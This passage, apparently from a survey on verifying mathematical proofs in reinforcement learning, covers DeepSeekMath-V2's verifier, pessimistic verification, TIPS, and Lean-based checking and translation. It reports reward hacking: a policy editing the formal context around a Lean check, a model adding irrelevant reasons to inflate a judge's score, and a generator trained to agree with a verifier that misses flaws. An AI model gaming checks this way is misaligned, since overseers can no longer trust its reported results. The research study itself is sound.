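| Small flaw, denied | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, denied | 0 | 1 | 0 |
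| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses, admitted | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses, denied | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Reporting a flaw in its own work increases the generator's reward only if the verifier also detects the flaw. When the verifier misses a fatal flaw, reporting it lowers the reward by 0.24, so the reward trains the generator to agree with the verifier.

As the generator improves, its errors get subtler and the verifier needs new training data. PRIME also updates its scorer during training, but it has answer labels to learn from. Shao and colleagues had their judges produce the labels:

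1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets 1. Otherwise the team discards it or sends it to a mathematician.

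In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, though they give no figure.

Repeated analyses help catch flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. But if it never detects a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier trains on that label. The generator also starts each round from the verifier's weights, so both may well miss the same flaws. Once people stop labeling, the checks ultimately depend on grades that mathematicians gave to earlier, weaker proofs.

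### Which results experts graded

Mathematicians graded the model's proofs for three competitions. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

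These grades are unusually direct evidence about whether the verifier can be trusted. The model had trained against the verifier and then searched for proofs that would pass, which made it more likely to exploit any errors in the verifier's judgment. Yet the proofs for the 20 problems that experts marked as fully solved had all passed 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its own work. The evidence covers only 24 problems, all of them contest problems with a known kind of solution.

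Some of the paper's other results rely on grades from the verifier itself. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. On 31 problems from the IMO's 2024 shortlist, its grades rose as it revised its proofs up to seven times. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to score well with this verifier, so the comparison is biased in its favor. Its higher grades could mean that its proofs are better, or that they contain flaws the verifier misses.

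### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw

Taking a majority vote over repeated checks works badly when each check misses most flaws. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if even one check reports a flaw. Suppose a single check notices a certain flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time. With seven independent checks, the two rules give:

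| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Sound proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30 | 2 |
| Majority of seven | 13 | Under 0.1 |
| Any of seven | 92 | 13 |

The simplest version repeats the same check of the whole proof. A "vertical" version splits the proof into short passages and checks each one closely. The "progressive" version, which worked best, first checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds a flaw, so catching obvious errors takes little computation.

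GPT-5-mini judged 300 human-graded proofs of olympiad problems, first with a single check and then with up to seven progressive checks. The share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, while the share of flawed proofs it rejected rose from about 68% to 84%. The harmonic mean of the two shares rose from 0.780 to 0.849, whereas majority voting barely changed it.

Some of the lost accuracy came from mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and the graders had marked as correct. Ten contained a critical error, six had a minor one, and the objection was nonsense in only four. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A pessimistic rule therefore needs a judge that rarely invents flaws, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to catch invented ones. Human grades are also less reliable as a final check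 than they look, since a model's objections exposed the graders' errors here and the researchers had to decide who was right.

The method also helped Gemini 3 Pro revise its proofs for the 2025 IMO. The researchers graded the proofs by hand, and the total was 13 points out of 42 without a verifier, 17 with 12 repeated checks of each whole proof, and 22 with progressive checks. Each total comes from a single run, and the score on one problem fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking.

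Huang and colleagues suggest using pessimistic verification in training but didn't try it. Rejecting any proof with a visible flaw is much like taking the minimum step score. Policies trained on that score learned to write one harmless sentence and stop, so the judge would have to count an unfinished proof as flawed.

Some evidence suggests that training suffers more when a judge overrates than when it underrates. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked an action. A program can compute the true reasons exactly, so they could train on deliberately faulty judges and track the true score throughout. One judge checked only that the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision. The model trained on it learned to add irrelevant reasons, and its score from that judge reached 0.940 while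 its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

In the main runs, overrating did about 2.3 times as much damage as underrating for the same rate of misranked explanations. Overrating also did more damage in repeat runs, but the results were too noisy to confirm the ratio. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which random wrong rejections did more harm than random wrong approvals. A policy can't exploit random errors, so pessimism probably matters most when the judge's wrong approvals follow a pattern the policy can learn.

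### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

A judge can also learn to assess steps without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS). The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction matches the known outcome and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the judge wrote, so it reinforces careful step checking whenever that checking leads to the right prediction.

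In one example, a solution evaluates $0^{(5^{6431564})}$ as 1 using the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The rule doesn't apply because 0 is the base here, not the exponent. A judge that detects this error will correctly predict that the solution is wrong.

Fan and colleagues derive a condition for this to work. If $Z$ is the judge's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $C$ what the judge has worked out before it starts writing, then

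$$I(Z;Y\mid C)\;\ge\; H(D\mid C)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,C)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus a term that grows with the judge's error rate $P_e$ (up to 50%), minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the last term is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps.

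The theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge finds the line containing the error, because reasoning that established only that there is an error somewhere could satisfy the bound. The experiments are better evidence. With 3,200 labeled solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench F1 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 of the largest Qwen PRM. An implicit PRM trained on 197,000 outcome labels reached only 41.5. Another 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points with the written reasoning but only 0.7 without it. In best-of-8, though, TIPS raised the reasoning model's accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

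The judge can also learn a shortcut, recognizing wrong solutions without finding what is wrong with them. This happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome predictions kept improving during training while its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judge's responses get shorter. This rule needs no step labels.

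This judge is checked against the outcome label, so it gets no reward for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. For proofs, the outcome labels would have to come from expert graders or another judge. A judge trained on problems with checkable answers might also work on proofs, but these experiments tested it only on mathematics solutions and agent tasks.

### What a formal checker guarantees

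Formal checking replaces a judge's opinion with a computation. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, give a small example. The premises are that $A$ implies $B$, that $B$ implies $C$, and that $A$ is true. A solution derives $C$ in two steps:

1. $A$ implies $B$, and $A$ is true, so $B$ is true.
2. $B$ is true, and $A$ implies $B$, so $C$ is true.

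For each step, a program called a solver searches for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Step 1 has no such case, so it is valid. Step 2 has one, with $B$ true and $C$ false, so it is invalid. $C$ does follow from the original premises, so a check of the conclusion alone would have accepted the solution.

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, gives the same kind of guarantee for much more advanced mathematics. In November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a proof of the conjecture found by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with the company's AI, Claude. To trust such a result, people have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but they don't have to follow the proof.

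If the policy writes proofs in Lean, the checker can supply step rewards directly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to mark the sound steps of each attempt and the first one that fails, then uses those marks as training rewards. In most settings tested, this worked better than rewarding only finished proofs.

A policy can still exploit the software around the checker. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports severe reward hacking in a run whose checks covered the proof's syntax and the target theorem but let the policy edit the surrounding formal context. Stricter inspection of the whole proof file largely stopped it. The checking therefore ultimately depends on Lean's core program, the formal statement, and the code that decides whether a file counts as a proof of that statement.

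### Translating prose into formal statements

Most policies write prose, which a checker can't process until a language model has translated each step. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of translation error. Error induction turns a valid step into a false statement, silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one, and semantic drift produces a statement with a different meaning.

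Silent correction is the most dangerous error in training because it rewards false steps. In one example, the researchers altered a number to make a step invalid. The translator declared $x$ to be a whole number instead of a real number, which made the premise $3^x = 5$ impossible. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean could prove the translated step.

Cornish and colleagues tested eight translators on 12,784 reasoning steps and altered versions of them. All four models fine-tuned for translation often turned invalid steps into provable statements, and the ones that handled valid steps best made this error most often. General-purpose models made it much less often. A prover can detect these errors only when someone already knows whether the original step was valid, so researchers can use it to test a translator but not to check each new translation.

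Dropping a condition can also make a true statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation that omits the condition that the set is non-empty is false, because the empty set is compact but has no point at which to attain a maximum. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of one translator's outputs changed the meaning.

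Passing Lean's syntax and type checks is weak evidence that a translation preserves the original statement's meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated 227 statements into Lean. Of these, 198 compiled, but only 131 also met the paper's test of faithfulness. Human reviewers agreed with 54 of the 67 rejections and judged the other 13 translations faithful.

One remedy is to show the translation to the person who wrote the step. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns the Lean version of a student's step back into ordinary language, so that the student can check whether it matches what they meant. This remedy doesn't work in training, where nobody is there to read millions of translations.

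*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) makes translation easier by using a simpler formal language. One language model translates the solution, then a second judges each step using algebra software and a solver. The method's average F1 on ProcessBench was 74.1, compared with 78.3 for the largest Qwen PRM. The tools make the calculations reliable, but language models still choose the calculations and interpret the results.

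### Step judges trained with formal tools

Another approach uses formal tools only to make training labels. Kamoi and colleagues had two language models write solutions in formal languages, so there was no prose to translate. Z3, a solver, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, then labeled 40,000 steps. PRMs trained on these labels also got better at judging steps written in prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step scored higher than a wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8% for the PRM built on Qwen 2.5 7B. In best-of-7 on mathematics problems, accuracy rose much less, from 64.8% to 66.2%.

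The labels are exact for the formal steps, but the PRM may not apply the same standard to prose. One of these PRMs lowered a step's score from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, even though the rounding was harmless in that problem.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, labeled prose proofs more directly. A language model wrote each proof in prose and Lean side by side, without seeing Lean's output. Lean then found the first step that failed, and a second model decided whether the mathematics or only the formal code was at fault. The researchers kept 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter judge. The table compares it with the same model trained on PRM800K for the same number of updates:

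| Training data | LeanPRM's own test: proofs with every step labeled correctly (%) | IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy (%) | ProcessBench: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| LeanPRM | 74.7 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

The gain on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad proofs, is better evidence that LeanPRM's labels help with proofs than the results on its own test, which comes from the same pipeline as its training data. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing gets 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% with only a prompt, so a small specialized judge is still far behind a strong general model.

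The labels are less exact than the use of Lean suggests. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the formal code, but in each of the two largest remaining categories, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 steps labeled wrong to be sound. Most of these errors are wrong rejections, which should be less dangerous in training than wrong approvals. But the language model that sorts the failures makes the final decision on which labels to keep, and its work was audited by another language model.

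Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose using their judge to train proof writers but have so far tested it only on proofs that already existed. When the judge chose among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.
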